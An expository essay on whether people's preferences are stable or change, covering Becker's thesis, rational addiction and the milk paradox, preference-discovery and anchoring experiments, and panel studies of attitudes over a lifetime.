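In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) examined how much a theory of fixed and universal tastes can explain. He compared models that differ in whether they allow changes in a person's information, prior beliefs or fundamental desires, which are what she wants independently of what she believes.

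A listener might value an evening at home at 5, and a concert at 10 if the pianist plays well and 2 if he plays badly. If she thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of playing well, the concert is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 to her on average, so she stays at home.

In the model Bradley calls classical conditioning, only new information can change her mind. If she learns for certain that the pianist will play well, the concert is worth 10 and she goes. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows her prior beliefs to shift, which can happen without her learning any fact for certain. If she hears a few muffled bars through a wall and now puts the chance of a good performance at 50 per cent, the concert is worth 6 and she goes. Generalised conditioning also allows her fundamental desires to change. If she still gives the pianist a 30 per cent chance of playing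 well but now values a good performance at 15 instead of 10, the concert is worth 5.9 and she goes.

Becker's thesis can account for the new information and the shifted beliefs, but not the changed desire, so it fails if even one real change of preference is of that last kind. Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A model of non-informational preference change* that such changes do occur, because experience and psychological changes can alter preferences without teaching people anything. They describe each option by its features, only some of which matter to a person at a given time. For example, a listener who could always hear the inner voices of a fugue might one day begin to care about them.

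Becker's defenders can try to explain the new desire as new information by describing the outcomes more fully. If the description includes how well trained the listener's ear is, a concert can be worth more with a trained ear than without one, and she may have learned only that her ear has improved. But if the description can also include that she now loves music, every change of desire counts as learning something about herself, and the relabelling problem returns. The two additions seem distinguishable, because we can check how well trained her ear is without asking what she wants, and we can't check her love of music that way. We can therefore reasonably treat her ear's training, but not her love of music, as a fact about her situation.

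A person who has never compared fugues with jazz may rank them for the first time, neither keeping an old preference nor reversing one. Strohmaier and Messerli count this as a preference change. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticizes Bradley's approach for disregarding such incomplete preferences, among other things. Stigler and Becker's approach has the same gap because it assumes a utility function that already ranks everything.

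### How milk came to look addictive

In 1988 Becker and the economist Kevin Murphy published a theory of rational addiction, which gives economists a chance to test some of these ideas on sales figures. In the 1977 account, the heroin user took more because she had become worse at producing euphoria. Becker and Murphy instead assume directly that past use makes each further unit more valuable. As Dragone and Raggi (2020) explain in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, the theory gives a smoker an addictive stock A, which follows the rule

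A(t) = c(t − 1) + (1 − δ)A(t − 1)

where c is how much she smokes and δ is the share of the stock that wears off each period. If she smokes ten packs a month and half the stock wears off each month, the stock settles at 20. The larger it is, the more she values another cigarette.

The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model is rational in the sense that she foresees how smoking now will affect her later and plans for it. If she expects a tax next year, she may cut down now, because a smaller stock of past smoking will make it easier to smoke less when cigarettes cost more. A short-sighted smoker would wait for the price to rise. Becker and Murphy also let her discount the future at a constant rate, although Stigler and Becker had thought this inconsistent with stable tastes.

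Economists usually tested the theory of rational addiction by checking whether this year's consumption of a good depended on both last year's and next year's. A link with last year would show that past use matters, and a link with next year would show that people plan ahead. Data on cigarettes fit the theory reasonably well. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same test to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

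Consumption of most things changes slowly, which can make people appear to plan ahead when they don't. Suppose that milk drinking has nothing to do with planning, and that each year's figure keeps 90 per cent of the previous year's distance from the average and adds a random shock. The best estimate of this year's distance from the average is then about half of last year's distance plus half of next year's. Next year's figure appears to matter a great deal, but only because neighbouring years resemble each other. Economists try to correct for this by using only the part of past and future consumption that prices can explain. Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that false results were still likely, for instance when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

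Dragone and Raggi tested the same Canadian goods again, using next year's price in place of next year's consumption, and only cigarettes passed. A 10 per cent higher cigarette price next year was associated with about 1.4 per cent less smoking this year, while the estimates for milk, eggs and oranges were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This only partly answers the objection based on milk. The estimated effect for milk was about twice as large as the one for cigarettes and in the opposite direction, but its margin of error was much wider, so the test doesn't rule out that some milk drinkers look ahead. Looking ahead wouldn't prove addiction either, since a household that stocks up on olive oil before a price rise is also looking ahead.

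The fall in cigarette sales before a price rise is stronger evidence that smokers plan ahead, since people who were stocking up would have bought more. But governments may find it easier to raise tobacco taxes when smoking is already declining, and sales would then fall before prices rose even if no smoker planned ahead.

Even a flawless test of whether smokers respond to future taxes would measure foresight, not stable tastes. A smoker who expects smoking to change her taste, and plans for it, would respond to next year's tax in the same way as one whose tastes are stable. Dragone and Raggi describe the theory as one in which past choices affect current *preferences*. Only the larger function that links her preferences to her history stays fixed. They also cite work by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who changed the model so that smokers lack self-control and fail to stick to their plans.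 These smokers respond to announced taxes too, so the test can't distinguish someone who is content with her smoking from someone who would welcome the government making it harder.

### As a method and as a claim about people

Stigler and Becker's advice to look first for changed prices and skills survives these objections quite well. As McPherson notes, stable tastes let economists use people's past responses to prices to predict their future responses. The advice goes wrong only when economists let no evidence count against it. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" that economists have largely ignored, though it makes both explanation and policy advice harder. An economist could avoid the blind spot by measuring changes in prices, beliefs and skill, and treating whatever they fail to explain as a possible change of taste, instead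 of inventing more capital to explain it.

Cserne thinks that no single verdict on such simple models fits every purpose, and the example of the music listener supports him. We can predict how much she will listen after a pay rise without knowing whether her musical capital or her taste has grown, but to decide whether a music course would be good for her, we have to know which of the two it would change.

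The claim about people is harder to defend. Its safest version is that some function of a person's circumstances and entire history never changes, which no choice could contradict and which doesn't tell us what anyone wants. A version with more content is that people with the same measured skills, beliefs and constraints choose alike, and that one person does too at different ages if those things stay the same. Caplan's evidence makes it doubtful that different people would choose alike, though someone may still trace the differences between them to skill or upbringing. Whether one person's tastes stay the same is a more open question. Sales of cigarettes or milk can't settle it, because they don't record what the buyers knew, what they could do or what they had come to care about.

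## Whether experience reveals preferences or creates them

Experimenters in a laboratory can control what people know about a good and how often they have tried it, which isn't possible with sales records. Even so, the same choices can have two explanations. Suppose Nora can have olives or crackers after lunch. She takes crackers on Monday and olives every day after that. She may always have had a taste for olives and discovered it on Tuesday. Or she may have had no settled preference on either day, taken the olives on Tuesday because the bowl was nearer, and stuck with them since because she likes to be consistent.

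The economist Charles Plott defended his discovered preference hypothesis in a 1996 chapter, *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar decision may choose impulsively and inconsistently at first, but that with practice, incentives and feedback, their choices come to fit tastes they already had. If he is right, the odd choices people make in their first hour in a laboratory come mostly from inexperience with the task.

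Many psychologists think instead that people construct a ranking when asked for one, using whatever cues the situation offers. On this view, practice could make people's answers more consistent without bringing them closer to a preference they already had.

### Why some tastes stay undiscovered

Even if people discover their tastes, they may not discover all of them. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) models a person, Alice, who is born with a fixed utility function she doesn't know. She has a rough idea of how much she would enjoy each good, and learns the exact amount by consuming enough of it. Alice plans ahead, never forgets what she has learned, and enjoys a good equally each time. The economists chose these assumptions to make learning easy, so real people would probably learn less than she does.

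When Alice tries something new, she gives up whatever she would have had instead. Suppose a restaurant always serves a soup that is worth 65 to her. It also serves a stew, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth 30 or 70. The stew is worth 50 on average, so she expects to lose 15 at the meal where she tries it. If it turns out to be worth 70, she gains 5 at every later meal, and if it turns out to be worth 30, she goes back to the soup. Her expected gain is therefore 2.5 per later meal, and she should try the stew only if she expects more than six later meals.

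A longer life doesn't always solve this. If Alice gives each meal 80 per cent of the weight of the one before, an endless series of later meals is worth only as much as four meals today, and the expected gain from trying the stew is 10. She is right to refuse it, given what she knows, but if the stew is worth 70 to her, she will never eat her favourite dish.

The result depends on Alice having to taste some minimum amount of the stew to learn whether she likes it. If a vanishingly small spoonful were enough, she would give up almost nothing by trying it. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, nobody can learn whether she likes apples by tasting an atom of one, and learning whether she likes a job or a marriage takes much more experience than tasting a food does.

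The model implies that people learn less about their tastes if they are poor, impatient, averse to risk or short-lived. People are also less likely to try goods that are rare, expensive or unattractive at first sight, or that compete with something they already enjoy. Uncertainty about a good can make them more willing to try it. If Alice thought the stew was worth either 10 or 90, it would still be worth 50 on average, but she would gain 12.5 per later meal by trying it, and two later meals would be enough to make trying it worthwhile.

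Alice's choices shift while she is learning and settle once nothing untried seems worth trying, but they may not settle on her true ranking. Her remaining mistakes will mostly be about goods she underrates, because she avoids those, whereas she tries the goods she overrates and corrects her mistake. An observer, or an AI system meant to help her, could watch her choose consistently for years and wrongly conclude that she knew what she liked.

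### An experiment with assigned tastes

The same economists tested these ideas online and reported the results in a 2019 paper, also called *Preference Discovery*. The 646 people who completed the experiment played a shopping game for real money. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, a player could buy three or six units of food. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points a unit. Ten imaginary fruits each appeared in about a quarter or half of the rounds.

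Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points. Players at first saw only a guess at that value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some games and up to 49 in others. Once a player bought a unit of a fruit, she saw its true value.

| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Players who had tried every good better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
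| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Players in the longer game had tried about 87 per cent of the goods by the end. Early on, they often reversed their choices, buying more of one fruit than another in one round and doing the opposite later. Reversals became less common after the fifth round. In the last three rounds of the longer game, 256 of 299 players bought nothing new. Their guesses were about right on average at the start, but by the last round their guesses about goods they had never tried were about 15 points too low.

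Delaney and colleagues conclude that losses from unlearned tastes could last forever. The slowdown in sampling makes this plausible, but a game of 20 rounds can't establish it. Unlearned tastes also don't account for all the lost points, because in about a fifth of choices players bought something they knew was worth less than another good on offer. Players also planned less well than Alice. Those with 10 rounds tried more of the available goods in the first round than those with 20, even though they had less time to use what they learned.

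The experiment shows how people would discover their true preferences if they had them. It can't show that people have them, because the experimenters assigned every player a true preference and the software revealed it on request. Outside the game, nobody assigns these values. One of the three economists expected to dislike celeriac but liked it when she finally tried some. She thinks she discovered a taste she already had, but her first good meal of celeriac could also have created it.

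### Rankings that depend on the question

The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed comes from experiments with gambles. One gamble might offer a 90 per cent chance of winning $10, and another a 15 per cent chance of winning $60. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose the likely win in pairs like this but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. These people had learned nothing new about the gambles between one answer and the next, unlike the players who changed their minds about imaginary fruit.

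In 1979, Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate preference reversals by repeating the experiments with real money and testing several explanations consistent with standard theory, but the reversals persisted. A common explanation is that when people price a bet, they start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, whereas when they choose between bets, they focus more on the odds. Those who think experience reveals preferences can answer that one method is biased and the other reveals the true preference, but they then need an independent reason to trust one method over the other.

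Some reversals are easier to reconcile with existing preferences. Christopher Hsee and colleagues asked people about two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who saw both favoured the second. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for a district, so those who saw both may have learned something about the candidates without changing what they wanted from a politician.

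People can also give stable answers without having stable tastes. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that asking people for a price makes them think of what similar goods cost. This would make their stated prices less sensitive than their choices to the other options in front of them. If so, someone who always offers $12 for a bottle of wine may be remembering what similar bottles cost rather than judging how much she likes it.

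### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They first asked whether the students would buy each product at an anchor price, which was the last two digits of the student's social security number in dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay. When a purchase was based on this maximum, the price was drawn at random and the student bought the product only if the price was no higher than the maximum, so students had no reason to misstate it.

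Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For an ordinary bottle of wine, the averages were about $28 and $9. Since the numbers are unrelated to taste in wine, the groups should have valued the bottle about equally.

Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, choose within it for arbitrary reasons, and then treat that choice as a precedent. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will offer more than $25 for the better one. Her answers then look as if they came from settled values, even though her first price was arbitrary.

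The students might have been trying to guess the keyboard's shop price, so the researchers also used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which no shop sells. In one experiment, 132 people heard the noise for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap did not close over nine trials.

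When people were given several anchors in a row, the first had the most lasting effect. One group considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and another considered them in reverse. By the last noise both groups had seen all three amounts, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who started with 90 asked for 63. People who treated each amount only as information would have had no reason to give the first one so much weight.

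The anchors may not have changed how much people disliked the noise. In an experiment with longer noises, people with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with low numbers $3.55. The researchers then asked everyone to rank the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. These people may have had a fairly settled view of how unpleasant the noise was, but no settled view of how much money would make up for it.

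### Weaker effects in later experiments

Later studies found much smaller effects for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure in a laboratory, using anchors that students generated randomly on a computer. When 79 students set selling prices for six goods, the correlations between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Only one of the six was statistically significant. Another 78 students stated what they would pay, and none of those correlations was significant. The researchers also found no effect on the prices of gambles.

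In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made the randomness even more obvious. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price below €10, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

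Ioannidis and colleagues then compared studies in which people had real money or goods at stake. Plainly random anchors had no overall effect on valuations, but there was a clear effect when people could have taken the anchors as informative. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought that their social security numbers were informative, though such numbers seem an unlikely source of information about wine. But the finding about plainly random anchors rests on only two papers, one of them by Ioannidis and colleagues.

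Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) examined 53 studies of anchored prices, a literature in which strong early results were followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement and finds a large average effect, but the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives to answer well.

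If people respond to anchors because they take them as information, their tastes may not have changed. Someone who would enjoy a keyboard enough to pay $80 shouldn't offer $80 if she thinks she can buy it elsewhere for $40. An anchor that changes her guess about that price can reasonably change her offer.

That explanation fits the noise experiments less well, since the participants had just heard the noise and had no shop price to guess. But in the one well-known attempt to replicate the nine-trial experiment, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a difference of only about 29 per cent between the high and low anchors. This was roughly half the original effect and not statistically significant, and they described it as a failure to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the result was too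 imprecise to rule out an effect even larger than the original. Nearly half the stated prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. It is therefore still uncertain how much an arbitrary number can change the price people put on an experience they have just had.

### Whether practice removes the anomalies

The evidence for Plott's hypothesis is strongest where people get feedback. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment on the Allais paradox, in which people give a sure gain more weight than the standard theory of choice under risk allows. Repeating the choices reduced this pattern only when people also saw the results. In other experiments, repeated trading narrowed the gap between what people demanded to give up a good and what they would pay for it. List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less reluctant than novices to part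 with an object they had just received.

Experience may also make people less susceptible to anchors. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had a larger effect on the wage demands of people with less education and less work experience. This fits the view that experience reveals preferences, since people who have often been paid for work may know better what an hour is worth to them, but they may also just know the going wage.

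People can also learn how a market works without learning anything about their own tastes. Suppose a seller is willing to sell a mug for $5 but asks for $8 because she expects to haggle. After a few rounds she realises that nobody haggles in this market and asks for $5. Practice has brought her asking price into line with what she already knew the mug was worth to her.

Markets can also bring people's bids together without revealing preferences they already had. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid on how much they would have to be paid to listen to the unpleasant noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same anchor price, either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the gap between groups with different anchors remained. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups.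 Someone who saw only one of these markets might have mistaken its final price for a measure of how unpleasant people found the noise.

The Amsterdam participants also traded their wine. Before trading, their stated prices differed from their group's average by a mean of €2.06, and afterwards by €1.64. People who were discovering a personal taste for wine would have no obvious reason to move towards the prices of strangers they happened to trade with. But the researchers suggest that participants may have used other people's offers to estimate the shop price, so this doesn't show that trading changed how much they liked the wine.

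### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists want policy to give people what they would have chosen if they had not made mistakes. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this aim rests on a picture of each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to work out what the agent wanted. The three critics say that economists have assumed this inner agent exists without any psychological account of how it would work.

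Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's main example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. A behavioural economist might ask which he would choose with full information, complete attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues answer that he might still want cake more when it is right in front of him. He need not have reasoned badly or believed anything false about either dessert. If so, correcting any mistakes would not change either choice.

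Plott's view has the same problem. Practice and feedback can correct people's mistakes about how an auction works or what a gamble usually pays, but correcting those mistakes leaves a single consistent ranking only if the person had one to begin with.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right for many cases. Ron asks for a useless medicine because he thinks it will cure his pneumonia. He wants to get well, and we can say which medicine would help without supposing that he has a hidden ranking of everything else. But Hausman's reply doesn't help with Joe, who has made no identifiable mistake.

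The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already suggested a way to judge people's welfare without assuming they have a hidden ranking. In their approach, a keyboard counts as better than a trackball for someone if she never picks the trackball when both are available, however the seller presents them. If her choice depends on the presentation, they leave the two unranked. Most of the business students would probably rank the keyboard above the trackball on this test, but many might have no ranking between the keyboard and $30. The approach avoids inventing preferences, though it may provide no ranking for the choices where people most need advice. It also needs a way to exclude choices like Ron's, which are consistent but rest on a false belief.

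Treating the inner agent as a convenient fiction may be enough for predicting choices, but it doesn't justify overruling someone's choice on the ground that she "really" wants something else. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they want at the time. Joe could then choose cake or fruit without anyone needing to know which he truly prefers.

### Observations that would tell them apart

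Settled choices alone do not show whether experience revealed people's preferences or created them. People may settle because they have found what they like, because they have stopped experimenting, or because they are repeating their earlier choices. Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning people different experiences and testing whether any resulting differences in their choices last.

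| What researchers could do | What would favour discovery | What would favour construction |
|---|---|---|
| Give groups different anchors or first samples, then let everyone try everything many times | The groups end up with the same average valuations | The groups stay apart |
| Ask experienced people to choose, set prices and rank the same goods | Their answers come to agree | Each method keeps producing its own ranking |
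| Let people trade in separate markets, then test them privately | People keep their own differences within each market | People in each market cluster around its price |
| Test people again after they have forgotten their earlier answers | The same ranking returns | The ranking changes with the new cues |

To make these tests fair to the discovery view, researchers would need to have people try the goods they usually avoid. Otherwise two groups' choices could stay different because each group had stopped sampling too early, as Alice did. The researchers would also need to tell everyone the shop prices, so that different guesses about prices did not look like different tastes.

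If people were randomly assigned to eat olives for a month, and a year later they still liked olives more than other people did, even though everyone was by then equally familiar with them, the month of eating olives would probably have created a taste. That would be evidence against the view that experience reveals preferences people already had, and also against the view that people make up a new ranking every time someone asks.

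Construction theorists should also say how people build their rankings, because "cues in the situation" could explain almost any choice after the fact. According to one specific proposal, decision by sampling, people judge an amount as large or small by comparing it with other amounts that come to mind. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* concludes that this model fails for a task in which people choose between two options. Other models of construction may do better, but the result shows that researchers can test and reject such models.

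Experience may also reveal some parts of a person's preferences and create others. The people who heard the noises reliably asked for more money to hear longer ones. Their anchors affected the prices they asked for but did not detectably change how they ranked the noise against a missed bus. They may have known which of two familiar experiences they would rather avoid and still have had to make up a price when asked for one.

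## How much preferences and values change over a lifetime

To study whether a taste lasts ten years, which an hour-long experiment can't show, researchers use panels. These surveys question the same people year after year. People often change their answers, but this doesn't always mean that their preferences have changed.

### Change, noise and shared shifts

Researchers usually start with the test-retest correlation, which measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another between two interviews. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

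People's answers to the same question in two interviews can have a correlation of only 0.5 even when nobody's underlying preferences have changed. Imagine a survey that asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Half of them have a settled level of 4 and the other half a settled level of 6. At each interview, a person's mood adds or subtracts one point at random, so the cautious half answer 3 or 5 and the bold half answer 5 or 7. A year later, everyone's settled level is the same, but half of them give an answer two points away from their first one. Settled differences between people make up half the variance in the answers and moods make up the rest, so the correlation between the two interviews is 0.5.

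Moods and real change could each produce a correlation of 0.5 between two interviews, but a third interview would help to tell them apart. If moods caused all the differences, the first and third answers would also correlate at 0.5, because moods don't get noisier over a longer gap. If people answered without error and their levels drifted steadily, that correlation would fall to 0.25.

A correlation also misses changes that everyone shares. If everyone became one point more cautious, the correlation would stay the same. Researchers therefore track averages too, though an average can stay the same when some people become more cautious and others less. Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable would be false if either kind of change occurred.

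### Attitudes to risk, patience and generosity

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how stable people's attitudes to risk are over time. They combined data from 33 panels, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. For some measures, people reported how willing they were to take risks, and for some, how often they did risky things, such as drinking. For others, they chose between gambles or pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst.

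Bagaïni and colleagues estimated each measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It averaged 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour and only 0.25 for gambles and similar tasks. About three quarters of the variation in task results was random error, so two sessions would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody changed. Self-ratings were nearly as stable as the main personality traits, and most stable in middle age. Correlations between repeated self-ratings fell as the gap between interviews grew. Random error alone wouldn't cause that, so some people's attitudes probably changed.

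The most reliable reports of risky behaviour were about smoking, at 0.91. This may reflect nicotine addiction rather than a stable taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues also point out that reports of risky behaviour partly measure opportunity, because people who own cars have more chances to drive dangerously.

The measures of risk preference also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and at about 0.1 or less for measures of different kinds. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these correlations. There may be no single "taste for risk" whose stability we could measure. A person's opinion of her own daring could stay the same for decades and still be a poor guide to which gambles she would take.

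*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects earlier studies that repeated experiments with the same people. Social preferences here mean how generous, trusting or cooperative people are, and time preferences mean how patient they are.

| Preference | Test-retest correlations, all studies | Studies with at least 100 people |
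|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Time | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Social | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 (one study) |

Correlations over several years were not clearly lower than those over a few weeks. As in the example with moods, we would expect this if most of the differences between sessions were noise. Chuang and Schechter warn that the published correlations may be too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their results, and journals are less likely to accept them.

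Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. People's answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable, but their choices in experiments were not, and their choices about risk were almost uncorrelated over time. Half of the participants had five years of schooling or less, and the games may have confused them. By contrast, *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports two choice tasks with high reliability and found that people's risk and time preferences were "remarkably stable". Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2021), in *Intertemporal stability of survey‐based measures of risk and time preferences*, found that six survey measures were stable over three waves between 2013 and 2015. The low correlations in Paraguay are therefore weak evidence that anyone's tastes changed.

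### Age, recessions and disasters

People become more cautious on average as they age. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Attitudes across the Life Course*, used Dutch and German panels and found that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about 65 and more slowly after that. The effects of ageing are hard to separate from those of belonging to a particular generation or living through particular events, and the researchers did so by controlling for economic conditions that might affect everyone's attitudes in a given year. But older people's caution may reflect their circumstances rather than a stronger taste for safety. A woman who loses her savings at sixty has fewer working years in which to replace them than she had at thirty, so the same gamble could do her more harm.

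Studies disagree about whether economic shocks change preferences. According to Chuang and Schechter, many found that changes in income, employment or health had no effect on risk or time preferences. Others found that the Great Recession made people more selfish or less willing to take risks. A sample of 666 Italian investors became more risk averse after the financial crisis, but the researchers found no change in the investors' individual circumstances that explained the increase.

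Some apparent changes in patience are probably changes in constraints. In one study that Chuang and Schechter describe, low-income Americans were more impatient for money just before payday than just after it. They were no more impatient for other rewards and took the same risks in experiments, so they were probably short of cash. In Nepal, researchers offered savings accounts to randomly chosen women, who then became more patient and more willing to take risks. Because the women were chosen at random, the accounts probably caused the difference. But the accounts may not have changed the women's tastes, since a woman with savings can better afford to wait or to lose money.

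People's choices can also vary from day to day while changing little from year to year. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes a study that measured the preferences of 2,266 people daily during 2020. Their risk aversion and patience varied with the daily change in COVID-19 hospitalisations, but the averages for each survey wave looked stable. Some of what panel researchers treat as noise may therefore be real but temporary change.

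Stress makes such changes harder to interpret. In an experiment that Chuang and Schechter cite, raising people's cortisol, a stress hormone, made them more risk-averse. But according to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, some tasks make mistakes look like particular risk preferences. If stress makes people pay less attention, they may make more mistakes and appear to have changed their preferences.

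Researchers who study wars and natural disasters usually have measurements only from afterwards, and they struggle to find a comparable group that escaped. Maarten Voors and colleagues (2012) found in *Violent Conflict and Behavior* that people in Burundi who had been exposed to more violence were more generous to their neighbours and took more risks, but nobody had tested these people before the war.

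The 2011 earthquake in Japan allowed a better test, because a national survey had already asked people about risk. In *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (2018), Chie Hanaoka, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe compared people's answers before and after the earthquake. Men who experienced stronger shaking became more willing to take risks, and the effect was about as large five years later. These men also gambled more, but the researchers found no such pattern among women. This is good evidence that one event can change people's choices for years. The men may have come to like risk more, or their beliefs may have changed, so that saving for a distant future seemed less worthwhile.

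### Settled attitudes and lasting updates

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared two accounts of how people's attitudes and habits develop. In the settled account, each person has a baseline formed early in life, and current events move her away from it only briefly. In the updating account, each change becomes the starting point for the next.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested these accounts on 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

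E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are her answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The key parameter is φ, the weight on the second answer relative to the first. If people have settled baselines, the first two answers predict the third equally well, so φ is 0.5. If people update and we can measure their views without error, only the second answer matters and φ is 1.

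For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 per cent of items showed no evidence of updating. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If every change had been temporary, about half of them (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people show evidence of lasting change. The number may be closer to 37, since some people who had changed for good would have been among the expected 129 anyway. Even 37 is less than 2 per cent of respondents.

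Party membership, churchgoing and views on gay rights showed more lasting change. Confidence in the leaders of the federal executive had the highest φ, but mainly because a new president took office during one of the panels. A new president can change people's confidence in the White House without changing what they want from a president. Some items, including political ideology and trust in other people, showed updating only among people aged thirty or younger.

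This method probably underestimates lasting change. Errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5, and α would absorb any shift that moved everyone equally. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different method and analysed the panels separately. The settled account fitted better in 71 per cent of 536 cases and the updating account in 16 per cent, while the rest were unclear. They note that a settled attitude can still change if circumstances change.

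Lersch (2023) looked for lasting change over periods longer than four years, using 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of the panels decades long. A model in which each person's attitudes followed their own gradual trend fitted 297 of the measures better than one with a fixed baseline. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. If people's answers typically differ by one point on a five-point scale, that is 0.07 of a point in ten years, or about a third of a point in fifty.

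Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues therefore measured how much people changed, rather than whether they changed at all, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They used 609 items from seven panels in the same five countries. After they set aside short-term fluctuations and error, change during the panel accounted for 9.4 per cent of the remaining variation on the median item, and no more than 26 per cent on any item. Stable differences between people accounted for the rest. Views on gender roles and civil liberties changed especially little.

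These stable differences include the effects of everything that happened before a panel began. A woman who changed her mind about religion at forty and joined a panel at sixty would count as stable. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's last interview, the share due to change usually fell, so longer panels would probably show more change.

Panel researchers can usually tell whether a person's answer has changed permanently, but not whether the person's values changed or only their beliefs. Researchers who collect repeated moral judgements to guide AI systems face similar problems.

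### Expecting to stay the same

People tend to think they changed a lot in the past and will change much less in the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted.

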